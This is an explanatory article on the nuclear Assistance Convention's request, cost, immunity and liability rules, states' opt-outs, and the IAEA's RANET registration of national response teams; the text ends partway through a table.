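# Requests for help under the nuclear Assistance Convention, and the IAEA's Response and Assistance Network

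## What the Assistance Convention is and how a state asks for help

The Assistance Convention (full title: Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency) is a 1986 treaty on how a country facing a radiation emergency can ask other countries for experts, equipment or medical care. The country can send its request directly to another government or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. A radiological emergency is one involving radiation from any source, not just a power plant, so a radioactive capsule missing from a hospital or building site can qualify. No party has to send help when another asks, but the parties have agreed on whom to call, what the request must contain, how to answer it, and who is in charge once a foreign team arrives.

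### Origins and parties

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene experts to draft two treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping countries deal with one. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed both texts by consensus, according to the Board's report, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (IAEA, 1986). The IAEA's General Conference adopted the treaties on 26 September. The second treaty, the Assistance Convention, entered into force on 26 February 1987.

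Four weeks is quick for two treaties, but the drafters had earlier work to build on. Watanabe's overview *Multilateral conventions*, published by the IAEA in 1987, traced the idea to a 1959 plan under which the agency would arrange help for any member state after an accident with radioactive material. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed a mutual assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963. The agency circulated model agreements in 1967 and issued guidelines on mutual emergency assistance in 1984, but using them was optional. At the last drafting session in 1986, the Swedish expert argued for going further, saying that having agreed on certain rules in advance would prove very valuable in an emergency.

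Much of the argument at that session concerned the other treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and whether it should cover accidents with nuclear weapons. That treaty lists the facilities and activities it covers, and requires a state to notify others only if a release crosses, or may cross, a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. The Assistance Convention has no such list or cross-border condition, so a state may ask for help even with an accident that threatens people in only one of its towns.

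The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's (NEA) *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 131 parties, made up of 127 states and four international organisations: the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. The list includes the most recent parties in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*, which are Liberia (September 2024), Uzbekistan (July 2025) and Kyrgyzstan (September 2025). The companion treaty has 136 parties, according to the NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

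A reactor disaster prompted the convention, but only 31 of its 127 member states have an operating nuclear power plant. The other 96 could still face an emergency from a neighbour's plant or a lost medical source. Many governments were slow to join. Canada and Denmark both signed on the first day, 26 September 1986, but Canada ratified in 2002 and Denmark in 2008, exactly 22 years after signing.

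### Making the request

Article 1 commits the parties in general terms to cooperate with one another and with the IAEA "to facilitate prompt assistance". The practical provisions are in Article 2, which the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces in full.

Any party that needs assistance may ask for it, whether or not the accident began on its own territory. For example, a country downwind of a damaged foreign reactor can make its own request without waiting for the country that owns the reactor. A party may ask any other party, directly or through the IAEA, or it may ask the IAEA itself or, where appropriate, another intergovernmental organisation. It can request teams and equipment and, under Article 2(5), medical treatment abroad or the temporary relocation of people into another party's territory.

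The requesting state must specify the scope and type of help it wants and, where practicable, give the other side the information it needs to judge how far it can meet the request. If the requesting state cannot specify the help, as may happen early in an accident, the two sides work it out together. Under Article 5, a state can also ask the IAEA for resources to make a first assessment of the emergency. Article 6 requires both sides to keep confidential information confidential and to use it only for the assistance they have agreed on.

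### The reply, and the absence of a duty to help

Under Article 2(3), a state that receives a request must "promptly decide and notify" the requesting state whether it is in a position to help, and on what scope and terms. This duty to answer is the closest the treaty comes to guaranteeing help. The treaty sets no time limit in hours for the reply and does not require a state to give reasons for refusing. The IAEA's summary, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, also states that each party decides for itself whether it can help, and how much.

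A state can follow every step correctly and still receive no help. But there are reasons not to impose a firm duty to send it. A government with only one specialist burns unit, or one aircraft fitted to search for radiation, may need it at home, especially if the same radioactive cloud is heading for its own cities. A firm duty would have needed exceptions for such cases, and states might have argued over them during an emergency. A quick refusal also has some use, since the requesting state can then ask another state.

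Before any accident, Article 2(4) requires the parties to identify experts, equipment and materials that they could make available to others, and to notify the IAEA of them and of the terms, "especially financial", on which they would do so. The duty is binding, but it applies only "within the limits of their capabilities", and each state judges its own limits, so a short list can satisfy it. The IAEA now keeps a register for this purpose, the Response and Assistance Network (RANET).

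### What the IAEA does with a request

When the IAEA receives a request, Article 2(6) gives it three tasks. It must make available suitable resources it has set aside for the purpose. It must promptly pass the request on to other states and international organisations that, according to its information, may have what the requesting state needs. And it must coordinate the resulting help internationally, if the requesting state wants it to. The IAEA's ability to identify likely helpers depends heavily on what resources states have reported to it under Article 2(4). A state can have the IAEA pass on its request and then manage everything else itself.

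In practice, the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre handles the request. According to the IAEA's *International assistance*, the centre first assesses an official request and gives the requesting state initial advice. The agency may then send a fact-finding mission to gather information, advise on the spot and recommend whether a larger assistance mission should follow. The larger mission may bring in RANET teams, and some experts may help from their own countries.

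Article 2(6) covers more states than the rest of Article 2. It requires the IAEA to respond to a request from a party "or a Member State", meaning any state that belongs to the agency, even one that has never joined the treaty. Comparing the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026) with the list of parties shows about 55 states that belong to the agency but are not parties. They include Ethiopia, Kenya and Venezuela, although Venezuela sent an expert to the drafting meeting in 1986.

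Such a state gets the IAEA's resources, its forwarding of the request and, if it wishes, its coordination. But Article 2(3) obliges parties to answer promptly only when the request comes from a "State Party", so a party that receives a forwarded request from Kenya has no duty under that article to reply promptly. The difference between membership and ratification has mattered since the first request, which followed the accident at Goiânia in Brazil. Brazil had signed the Convention on the first day but ratified it only in December 1990, three years after the accident. Bolivia joined the Convention in 2003, El Salvador in 2005 and Georgia in 2018, and in any earlier emergency they would have had to rely on their IAEA membership.

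### Who is in charge, and who picks up the telephone

Unless the two sides agree otherwise, Article 3 gives the requesting state overall direction, control, coordination and supervision of the assistance within its territory. This may reassure a government that hesitates to ask for help because it fears losing control of the response. The assisting state should consult the requesting state and name one person to take charge of its people and equipment and keep immediate operational supervision over them, in cooperation with the local authorities. For example, the host government would decide which scrapyard a foreign team searches and when, and the team's leader would decide who carries the detector.

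In return, the host must provide local facilities and services as far as it is able, and protect the visiting personnel and their equipment, which remains the property of the side that brought it. When patients are treated abroad, however, the state that receives them coordinates the help on its own territory. Under Article 11, either side may ask in writing to end the assistance at any time, after consultations. The treaty also has rules on costs, immunities for the visiting team and claims for damage.

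Under Article 4, each party must make known its competent authorities and point of contact, which are authorized to make and receive requests and to accept offers of help. El Salvador, for instance, designated its Ministry of Public Health and Social Security when it joined. The points of contact and a focal point inside the IAEA must be available continuously. Parties must report any change promptly, and the agency must pass the details on regularly. An out-of-date telephone number can delay a request by a night. The article also establishes who may commit the country, which a hospital director or plant manager usually cannot do. The IAEA sets out the practical steps in its *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication*, which applies to all countries, whether or not they are parties.

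### What counts as an invocation

An invocation is a state's request for help under the Assistance Convention. A request sent directly to another party, rather than through the IAEA, also counts if it relies on Article 2. The treaty does not expressly require states to tell the IAEA about direct requests, so the agency's count may miss some.

Two neighbouring states can also help each other under a separate agreement, or with no agreement at all, and a purely bilateral request of that kind does not invoke the Convention. Article 1 encourages bilateral and multilateral arrangements, and Article 12 preserves states' rights and obligations under other agreements. The help may be identical whatever its legal basis, and in old accident reports it can be hard to tell which basis a government had in mind.

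After a widely reported accident, foreign governments may offer teams before the affected state has decided whether to ask for help. The contact points under Article 4 have authority to accept offers, but the procedure in Article 2 starts with a request, not an offer. This matters legally because the treaty's main protection against damage claims covers harm caused in the course of providing "the assistance requested". A team responding to its own government's offer would be wise to get a written request before setting out.

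### Where the time goes

The time between an accident and the first foreign help has three parts. Time to recognition runs from the accident to its discovery, time to request from discovery to the request for help, and time to arrival from the request to the first help received.

In an invented example, a crew checking pipeline welds loses a small radioactive source on 1 March, and a labourer takes it home. On 15 March a doctor recognises the labourer's burns as radiation injuries and alerts the authorities. The government spends three days establishing what happened and whether it can cope, then sends a request to the IAEA on 18 March. Two foreign specialists, the first outside help, reach the hospital on 20 March. The time to recognition is 14 days, the time to request is 3 days and the time to arrival is 2 days.

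The treaty most directly affects the last of these. Contact points that answer at night, a list of likely helpers and the duty to reply promptly all save time once a state has made a request. Remote help can save more. If a specialist abroad had examined photographs of the burns on the evening of 18 March, help would have arrived in a few hours instead of two days.

The treaty has less influence over how long a state takes to ask for help. A government has fewer reasons to delay if it knows whom to call and that it will keep control of the operation. But under Article 2, a state "may call" for assistance, and no clause obliges it to ask or sets a deadline for asking. Pride, secrecy or uncertainty about the size of the problem can delay a request by days.

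The procedure starts only once somebody knows that there is an emergency, so it does almost nothing to help a state recognise one. The treaty can help with recognition only in advance. Under Article 5, states may ask the IAEA for help with training, emergency plans and radiation monitoring programmes. In the invented case, even if foreign specialists had arrived at the moment of the request, they would have come 17 days after the source went missing.

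## What the treaty says about costs, immunities and claims

Articles 6 to 10 of the Assistance Convention (as reproduced by the Centre for International Law) set default rules on who pays for a team that one state sends to help another, whether the local police can arrest its members, and who compensates a householder if the team breaks something. A state may decline some of the most important of these rules when it joins, and 40 of the 127 member states have declined or qualified at least one.

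### Who pays for the team

Under Article 7, the assisting party, which may be a state or an international organisation, decides whether to offer help free or charge all or part of the cost. When considering free help, it must take into account the nature of the emergency, the place where it originated, the needs of developing countries, the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities, and any other relevant factor. The place of origin probably matters because a country contaminated by a neighbour's reactor has a better claim to free help than the neighbour does. The assisting party only has to consider these factors, so it could still charge a poor country.

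When the help is not free, the requesting state reimburses the assisting party for the people and organisations that acted on its behalf, and for any other expenses of the assistance that the requesting state has not already paid directly. It must pay promptly after the assisting party asks for reimbursement, unless the two sides agree otherwise. Except for local costs, the money must be freely transferable, which means the assisting party can take it out of the country.

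The treaty has no price list or cost ceiling. The assisting party may waive or postpone payment at any time, even after its team has gone home, with due consideration for the needs of developing countries.

Article 7 does not clearly settle whether help must be reimbursed when nobody has discussed payment. The United States declared on signing in 1986 (in a declaration reproduced in the IAEA's 1987 circular), and again on ratifying in 1988, that reimbursement is among the terms of its help unless it explicitly specifies otherwise or waives reimbursement. A government that accepts an American team without discussing the price should therefore expect a bill. Egypt declared that it interprets Article 7 to mean that states considering a request should take special account of developing countries' needs, but this interpretation does not bind the states that send help. RANET has its own rules on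 insurance and initial expenses.

### Arrest, taxes, customs and transit

Article 8 places a general duty on the requesting state to give visiting personnel the privileges, immunities and facilities they need to do their work. The specific protections in paragraph 2 cover only people whose names that state has received and accepted. An expert who joins the team without being on the list is covered only by the general duty.

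People on the list are immune from arrest, detention and legal process in the host state, including criminal, civil and administrative cases, for anything they do or fail to do in performing their duties. This would protect a technician who damages a building while moving a detector, but not one who injures somebody while off duty. The immunity applies only to the host's jurisdiction, so the technician's home state can still prosecute. Team members must respect local law and stay out of the host's domestic affairs, but a host that has granted immunity can do little about a breach except complain to the assisting government or ask to end the mission.

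The same people are exempt from taxes, duties and charges on their assistance work, except those normally included in the price of goods and services. For example, an expert would owe the host country no income tax on a fee for the mission, but would still pay sales tax on meals.

Equipment also enters free of tax and duty, and the host may not seize or requisition it. This matters in an emergency, when a government short of radiation detectors might be tempted to keep the visiting team's. The host must ensure that the equipment goes back and, if the assisting party asks, must arrange decontamination as far as it can. It must also make it easier for people and equipment to enter, stay and leave. The host need not give immunities to its own nationals or permanent residents, so a Peruvian doctor who works in Paris and flies to Peru with a French team might have no immunity there.

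A team may have to cross other countries on the way. Under Article 9, every party must "seek to facilitate" the transit of people and equipment when the requesting or assisting side asks. This is only a duty to try, and it has no deadline. The immunities in Article 8 bind only the requesting state, so customs officers in a third country could hold up a case of instruments without breaching that article. Saudi Arabia has declared that it will not be bound to facilitate transit unless it has diplomatic relations with the states concerned at the time. Syria entered a reservation to Article 9 when it ratified in 2018.

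### What the team learns and may publish

Article 6 restricts the use of confidential information to the agreed assistance. It does not define confidential information, set an end date for the duty, or make an exception for safety warnings. Read strictly, it would prevent an engineer who discovered a defect in a foreign reactor from using confidential information to check a similar reactor at home unless the host agreed.

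The assisting party must also make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before it releases information to the public about its help. This rule is weaker than the one on confidential information because it does not require the host's permission, but a host that wants to keep an embarrassing accident quiet can still delay a press release. The two rules may reassure a government that fears exposure while making it harder for people outside the mission to learn from what happened. A householder with a damage claim might also find that the team's records are confidential.

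### Damage, injury and claims

Article 10(2) puts most of the legal risk of a mission on the state that asked for it. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or the environment that occur in the requesting state's territory, or another area under its control, in the course of the assistance. The requesting state may not sue the assisting party or anyone acting on its behalf for such harm. If somebody else sues them, the requesting state must take over the case and protect them from the cost. It must also compensate the assisting side for death or injury among its personnel and for lost or damaged equipment, other than consumables.

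The householder in such a case has a defendant to claim against, but no guarantee of payment. The treaty obliges the host government to deal with the claim, while national law determines whether it succeeds and how much it is worth. The treaty does not set a minimum sum or create a fund.

Because the rule depends on where the damage occurs, it should also cover experts who never travel. If a laboratory abroad miscalculates a radiation dose and a patient in the requesting state receives the wrong treatment, Article 10 applies because the harm occurs in that state. But if the assisting state flies the patient to one of its own hospitals and a surgeon there makes a mistake, Article 10 does not apply, and the two governments would need a separate agreement. Article 10 also does not cover damage in a neighbouring country.

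The protection does not apply when the individuals who caused the harm committed wilful misconduct, such as deliberately wrecking a house. It does cover ordinary negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Unless a state has declared otherwise, it also covers gross negligence, a much more serious failure such as ignoring a clear written warning. The treaty does not define any of these terms, and legal systems distinguish between them differently.

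Article 10(4) adds that a state need not apply these rules "to its nationals or permanent residents". This most naturally means that the state need not protect local people who work for the foreign team. If it also let a state ignore claims whenever the victim was one of its own citizens, the article would have little effect.

### The states that opted out

According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), work in the mid-1960s on a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance ended with the view that such an agreement was unattainable. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in the United States, governments settled for optional guidelines, issued in 1984, because a binding treaty would take time. Letting each state decline the clauses it found hardest to accept probably helped governments agree on a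 treaty in 1986.

Article 8(9) allows a state to declare that it is not bound, in whole or in part, by the specific immunities and exemptions in Article 8(2) and 8(3). Article 10(5) allows it to exclude Article 10(2) in whole or in part, or only in cases of gross negligence. A state must make these declarations when it signs or joins, so it cannot opt out after an accident. It can withdraw them at any time, including when it asks for help.

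Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, reproduces the declarations that states have deposited. The following count compares them with the 127 states on the OECD NEA's list of parties.

| Provision | Excluded entirely | Limited or qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8(2) and (3), immunities and exemptions | 20 states: Algeria, Argentina, Australia, Bolivia, Canada, France, India, Iran, Ireland, Monaco, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, Syria, Thailand | 13 states: Denmark, Egypt, Eritrea, Iraq, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Sri Lanka, Sweden, Türkiye, United Kingdom |
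| Article 10(2), claims and compensation | 24 states: Algeria, Argentina, Bolivia, Cambodia, Canada, Colombia, El Salvador, France, India, Iran, Ireland, Israel, Monaco, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, Sri Lanka, Syria, Thailand, Türkiye | 8 states, for gross negligence: Austria, China, Denmark, Finland, Iraq, Italy, Pakistan, Sweden |

The United States is missing from the table because it applies other states' opt-outs back to them. A few entries are matters of judgement. Egypt and Sri Lanka, for example, accept Article 8 subject to their own law, and it is hard to tell how much protection that leaves. Iraq wrote its gross negligence clause under the heading of Article 8 but relied on Article 10(5). Sweden's declaration reserves a right to recover money from the person at fault.

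Only seven of the 24 states that exclude Article 10(2) entirely have an operating nuclear power plant: Argentina, Canada, France, India, Iran, South Korea and Spain.

The declarations have also lasted. Argentina, Australia, Austria, China, Finland, France and India still have the declarations under Article 8 or 10 that the IAEA's 1997 circular recorded. Bulgaria, Hungary and Mongolia had withdrawn declarations by 1997, but those were about settling disputes. Of the 16 states that have joined since the start of 2018, Cambodia, Myanmar and Syria excluded Article 10(2).

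### The reasons they gave

Most declarations give no reason. France, Canada and India each state in a line or two that they are not bound. The IAEA's 1987 circular adds little, although India said on signing that it intended to make reservations to certain articles, and Canada reserved the right to make declarations later, which it did in 2002.

Iraq came closest to giving a reason for its position when it asked for gross negligence to be taken out of "absolute immunity" so that the assisting party would not escape responsibility. Saudi Arabia intends to apply local law to decide the procedure for claims. Sweden will initially let the foreign assisting party keep its protection, but reserves the right to reclaim compensation from anyone who caused damage intentionally or through gross negligence. It will also reduce awards where the injured person was partly at fault.

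Many of the qualifications to Article 8 are narrower. Eritrea permits lawsuits over car accidents and refuses immunity for traffic violations. Italy will not exempt anyone from value-added tax. Japan grants people acting on behalf of an assisting party only the income tax relief available under its tax treaty with their country of residence.

The United Kingdom must grant the immunities to another state only as far as that state must grant them to the United Kingdom. It also exempts personnel only from income tax on salaries paid by the assisting state, and only when the help is free. If a state excludes provisions of either article, the United States is not bound by them towards that state. Canada has excluded Article 10(2), for example, so the United States owes a Canadian team no protection under that paragraph. A government that opts out to save money when it receives help may therefore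 leave its own experts with less protection abroad. Under general treaty law, too, a reservation normally changes both states' obligations towards each other.

States can still agree on better terms for a single mission. Article 10(2) applies "unless otherwise agreed", and a state that has opted out can promise in writing to bear the claims. Such a promise would naturally go in the Assistance Action Plan, which sets out a mission's tasks, costs, logistics and leadership. The roughly 55 IAEA members outside the Convention need an agreement even more, since neither they nor their helpers have rights under Articles 7 to 10.

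### Who pays for a damaged house

In an invented example, state A asks state B to help it find a lost radioactive source in a residential street. B sends a team on condition that A reimburses the cost of 150,000 euros. While the team searches a house, a technician misjudges how much weight a floor can bear. A heavy shielding container falls through the floor, injuring one of B's experts and damaging the house, worth 80,000 euros, beyond repair. The expert's treatment and lost earnings come to 60,000 euros. Nobody on the team is a citizen or resident of A.

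The 150,000 euros fall under Article 7, so A pays them regardless of any declaration it has made about claims. If B had offered the team free of charge, B would bear the cost.

If A has made no declaration, it must take over the owner's claim and cannot pass the cost to B. If A's law awards the full value, A pays 80,000 euros, but if it caps awards at 50,000 euros, the owner loses the other 30,000. A also compensates B's side for the injury. In the most expensive case, the mission costs A 290,000 euros.

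If A has excluded Article 10(2), it owes nothing under the treaty for the house or the injury. The owner can try to sue the technician or B, and if the claim succeeds, B's side pays the 80,000 euros. B or its insurer will probably also have to cover the expert's 60,000 euros, unless A's own law gives the expert a claim.

Now suppose A has excluded only gross negligence. A pays for the technician's ordinary misjudgement, as it would have without a declaration. But if A's engineers had warned in writing that the floor would not hold and the team ignored them, a court might well call the negligence gross. A could then refuse to take over the owner's claim, and could refuse to compensate the expert if the same gross negligence caused the injury. If the expert had instead broken a leg in an unrelated fall, A would still owe that compensation.

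| Cost | No declaration by A | A has excluded Article 10(2) | A has excluded gross negligence, and the negligence was gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, 150,000 euros | A | A | A |
| House, 80,000 euros | A, as far as its law allows | B's side if the owner can sue, otherwise the owner | B's side if the owner can sue, otherwise the owner |
| Injured expert, 60,000 euros | A | B or its insurer | B or its insurer, if the same negligence caused the injury |
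| Most that A owes under the treaty | 290,000 euros | 150,000 euros | 150,000 euros |

Whether the owner can sue also depends on Article 8. Eighteen states have excluded both sets of rules entirely, and Israel and Türkiye have excluded Article 10(2) and immunity from civil suits. In those 20 states, the technician could face a claim in a local court, and the government would have no duty to intervene. Cambodia, Colombia and El Salvador have excluded Article 10(2) but kept the immunity. In those three states, the owner could not sue the technician, and the government would have no treaty duty to pay. B might also claim the immunity that states generally have in foreign courts.

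The same gap appears in some states that have excluded only gross negligence. Austria, China, Finland and Italy still grant the technician immunity for acts in the course of duty, including grossly negligent ones. If a team destroyed a house by ignoring a warning, the owner might therefore be worse off under the treaty than if the team had made an honest mistake. Denmark avoids this by removing both protections for gross negligence.

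It is also unclear whether A must reimburse B for the damages B paid to the owner. B might argue that Article 7 includes them because it covers "all expenses in connection with the assistance". A would reply that this would make its declaration under Article 10 pointless. A has the better argument, but the text does not settle the point, so a careful government would deal with it before the team leaves.

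### Would helpers come without protection?

There are good reasons for the host to carry the risk of a mission. A government that sends a team usually gains little from it and may face claims in an unfamiliar court. Its experts have to work quickly, sometimes in buildings they have never seen. Radiation can also cause illness years later, when it may be hard to tell the effects of the accident from those of a mistake by the team.

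The International Expert Group on Nuclear Liability (INLEX), which advises the IAEA's Director General, considered Article 10 in 2014. It noted that a significant number of states had made reservations to the article and that a reservation might affect other states' willingness to help. It did not report that any state had refused.

The early American nuclear industry offers a parallel, which McRae, a lawyer at the US Department of Energy, recounts in the IAEA's *International Expert Group on Nuclear Liability (INLEX)* (2024). In the 1950s the United States changed its law to let private companies build and run nuclear power plants, but none came forward because they feared the liability. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability, required operators to carry insurance and protected others who might be legally liable. The country went on to build the largest fleet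 of nuclear plants in the world.

The parallel is evidence that fear of liability can deter people from taking part, but it is weaker evidence about emergency teams. A company deciding whether to own a reactor for decades faces far larger possible losses than a government lending six experts for a week, and governments also help for reasons of solidarity, diplomacy or self-protection.

The opposing concern is that people harmed by foreign helpers may have no effective remedy. Bartolini (2021), in *Attribution of Conduct and Liability Issues Arising from International Disaster Relief Missions*, examined harm by relief personnel of all kinds, including private individuals' claims against them. Bartolini found that practice on such claims was far from uniform and had several shortcomings, and criticised the "shortsighted attitude" of those responsible for addressing them. The article also discusses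 the uncertainty over which state or organisation is responsible when many take part in a mission.

That uncertainty could arise after a radiation accident too. If experts from three countries and the IAEA plan a search together, the owner of a damaged house may not know whom to sue. Article 10(2) can help the victim by directing the claim to a single, nearby government. But that government may have caused the original accident by neglecting its own controls, and it also has to pay for mistakes made by others. A poor country might reasonably object to paying for the negligence of experts from a rich one, especially if it must also reimburse their fees. A team that never has to pay for its mistakes also has less reason to be careful, which was Iraq's concern about gross negligence.

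The treaties on civil liability for nuclear damage are better for victims than Article 10. As McRae explains, the plant's operator is liable without proof of fault and must carry insurance so that there is money to pay victims, who cannot bring claims against suppliers, lenders or anyone else. Article 10 gives helpers similar protection from claims but does not require the host to be liable without fault, to hold insurance or to treat all victims alike.

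INLEX concluded that Article 10 has little practical relevance where one of those liability treaties covers the accident, because the operator would be liable for the nuclear damage in any case. According to the IAEA, at least one of the treaties covers about three-quarters of the world's operating civil power reactors. But the treaties exclude finished radioactive sources, such as those used in hospitals and on building sites. Ordinary national law covers these, and INLEX has recommended that states require users of the most powerful ones to carry insurance. Article 10 therefore matters most after accidents with lost or damaged sources, when there may be no insured operator to pay. INLEX also pointed out that Article 10 can apply only if the Convention does, so states should make clear in each case whether they have invoked the Convention.

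Norway's arrangement protects both claimants and visiting personnel better than most. Norway has declined to give visiting personnel immunity from civil suits, so a householder can bring a claim in an ordinary court. But it has kept Article 10(2), so it must take over the claim and bear the cost itself, and the visiting expert does not have to pay.

### Disputes so far

No arbitral award or International Court of Justice judgment on Articles 6 to 10 is on record. Verdragenbank lists no formal objections about costs or claims. The only objections it lists are Israel's, made in 1989, to statements by Iraq and Saudi Arabia that joining the Convention did not mean recognising Israel.

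The absence of cases is weak evidence that the rules work well. Under Article 13, states first consult each other, and neither side has to publish what they discuss. Either can take the matter to arbitration or to the Court only after a year without a settlement, and 36 member states, including China, France, India, Russia and the United States, have opted out of that procedure in whole or in part. A government may also prefer to pay for a broken wall rather than argue with a country that sent help. The householder cannot use Article 13, since it covers only disputes between parties or between a party and the IAEA.

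## How the network registers teams and sends them

The Assistance Convention obliges its parties to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend, but it does not set up any teams. The IAEA began organising teams in 2000 through the Emergency Response Network (ERNET), the forerunner of RANET. RANET keeps a register of national teams and has a standard procedure for sending them. Governments still decide whether to ask for help, whether to offer it and on what terms, so the speed of a mission depends heavily on how quickly they decide.

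### Why states stayed out of the first network

ERNET was meant to consist of qualified teams that could leave at short notice, in principle for emergencies in their own region. To join, a team had to meet detailed capability requirements, take part in exercises and follow the IAEA's safety standards.

According to the IAEA's *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities* (2001), national officials supported the idea and thought the ERNET manual was one of the best documents the agency's emergency unit had recently produced. Several were looking into how their countries could contribute. At least one participant doubted the regional principle, because after a large accident the neighbouring countries would probably need their teams at home.

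Two years later, hardly any state had applied. The IAEA's *Report of the Second Meeting* (2003) records no applications until shortly before the June meeting, when Slovenia, Brazil and France put forward ten teams between them. Participants worried about staff, equipment, training, legal issues and oversight. A working group led by Stephen Solomon of Australia also wanted the IAEA to clarify that teams working from their own countries could qualify for some functions. Some laboratories may have assumed they could not join unless their staff could travel. The report does not rank these problems or link them to particular states.

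At the same meeting an IAEA official singled out France, India, Norway, Russia and the United States for their help in recent emergencies, but of the five only France had applied to join. The other four were helping without taking on ERNET's standing requirements, so unwillingness to help was probably not the main obstacle. The IAEA also lacked the staff to develop the system further, partly because its emergency unit faced other demands after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

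The officials recommended a separate meeting with the states most likely to send help. That meeting, in March 2004, produced a new concept and a completely new draft of the manual. According to the foreword of the current manual, the IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network* (2018), the competent authorities accepted the draft in July 2005 as resolving the critical issues that had kept states from joining. The IAEA's *Report of the Third Meeting* (2005) records a more reserved response, in which the working session "took note" of the document and wanted more authorities to be encouraged to join.

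The IAEA published the new manual in 2006 and renamed the network RANET, but this version also started slowly. UPI's *Radiation response network launched* (2008) reported that the network had become operational with four states: Finland, Mexico, Sri Lanka and the United States. None of the three applicants from 2003 was among them. The United States initially registered to analyse nuclear data and model radioactive plumes, according to the IAEA. Experts can do both remotely. Mexico and Sri Lanka offered to search for lost radioactive sources, among other things.

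The 2010 edition rearranged the types of help to make registration easier, and the 2013 edition added advice on managing an accident inside a nuclear plant. The 2018 edition added map-making from radiation measurements, example forms for requests and offers, and a customs document. The IAEA calls the 2018 edition the sixth and most recent, counting the two for ERNET, and no later one appears to have replaced it.

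### What a state can register

The 2018 manual divides national assistance capabilities into eight functional areas, which contain 46 specific capabilities.

| Functional area | Number of capabilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installation assessment and advice | 8 | Reactor design, accident analysis, spent fuel storage |
| Source search and recovery | 5 | Searches on foot, by vehicle, from the air and at sea |
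| Radiation survey | 5 | Measurements on the ground and from aircraft |
| Sampling and analysis | 6 | Soil and water samples, evidence management |
| Radiological assessment and advice | 8 | Spread through air or water, dose predictions, mapping |
| Decontamination | 2 | Advice and practical support |
| Medical support | 4 | Triage, emergency treatment, psychological support |
| Dose assessment | 8 | Estimating a patient's dose from blood cells |

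For each capability, the state specifies whether it can send a team, help from home, or both. For five of the capabilities, it can also register a field team with expertise in actual or suspected malicious acts. States that offer advice on nuclear power plants must specify the reactor types they know, since an expert on one design may be of little use with another. A state can also list equipment it might donate, lend or sell, such as radiation detectors, pumps or robots. The IAEA can use the same procedure to arrange help that is not on the list.

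### Who fills in the form

Only the competent authority can register a capability. It signs the form and sends it through the foreign ministry or the country's permanent mission, its diplomatic office at the IAEA. The IAEA checks the entry against the manual's specifications and requests any missing details. If the IAEA rejects a capability, it must explain why in a letter.

A university laboratory or hospital cannot register itself and must go through the competent authority. Private companies must do the same, and the authority must certify that their equipment or services are suitable and keep the certification current. This gives the IAEA one government office to call and makes that office responsible for the quality of what it has listed. It also means that a company cannot join the network if the authority has no interest in registering it.

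A state that signs agrees to meet the manual's requirements, although these do not override its national rules. It also agrees to pay for maintaining its own capabilities and appoints a coordinator for them. Team members need valid passports, current vaccinations and a signed statement that they are willing to go. If the disaster has destroyed local infrastructure, the team should bring food and water for its first 72 hours.

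At least once every two years, the state must check that everything it has registered is still available and update its entry. It must report significant changes sooner. The IAEA also asks for confirmation every two years. These checks should show when a registered laboratory has closed, but they depend on the state's own account of its teams.

A team from the IAEA, sometimes with experts from other members, can review a capability only if the state asks. If the reviewers find it is not good enough for work abroad, the IAEA removes it from the register until the state fixes the problems. A government that suspects one of its teams is weak therefore has a reason not to ask. The IAEA can also learn about a team's quality by watching exercises or working with it on a mission.

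### No duty to send a registered team

Registration does not oblige a state to help. When a request arrives, its competent authority decides whether the state's experts and equipment are available. This fits the Convention and probably makes governments more willing to register. A binding promise might have led them to list only what they could always spare. But a requesting state cannot count on any particular entry, and a long register may make more help seem available than would come.

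Some states have publicly described the approval they require. The United Arab Emirates joined the network in March 2024, according to Aletihad's *UAE joins International Atomic Energy Agency Response and Assistance Network* (2024). Any help it gives has to go through a national approvals process, according to *UAE helps strengthen international nuclear emergency response*. The American entry has included a medical team from the Radiation Emergency Assistance Center/Training Site (REAC/TS), a US Department of Energy centre. According to REAC/TS's *Response Assistance Network (RANET) Asset*, its staff can go abroad with the approval of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and security.

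### Lithuania's entry

The IAEA keeps the detailed register on a restricted website, but some countries publish the areas in which they have registered. The HERCA Working Group on Emergencies' *Country Fact Sheets* (2024), a collection from European radiation protection authorities, shows that Lithuania has registered in all eight areas except medical support.

Lithuania offers advice on nuclear installations, although it no longer has an operating nuclear power plant. It is dismantling the two reactors at Ignalina, which are of the same Soviet type as those at Chernobyl, and its engineers' knowledge of that design may be part of the reason it offers this advice. The fact sheet does not give the size of a Lithuanian team or the types of reactor on which it can advise. The requesting state would learn these details from an offer.

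Entries differ widely across Europe. Bulgaria has registered in all eight areas. Austria offers source searches and radiation surveys, which are mostly fieldwork. Ireland offers sampling and analysis and radiological assessment, much of which it could do without sending a team abroad. Cyprus's 2019 fact sheet lists its capabilities as "not declared".

### From request to departure

The following table divides the process in the IAEA's 2018 manual, from request to mission, into eight steps. Six need a decision by at least one government. The manual calls for timely action but sets no deadline in hours for these decisions.

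| Step | Who acts | Government decision that can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Competent authority or permanent mission | Whether to ask, and for what |
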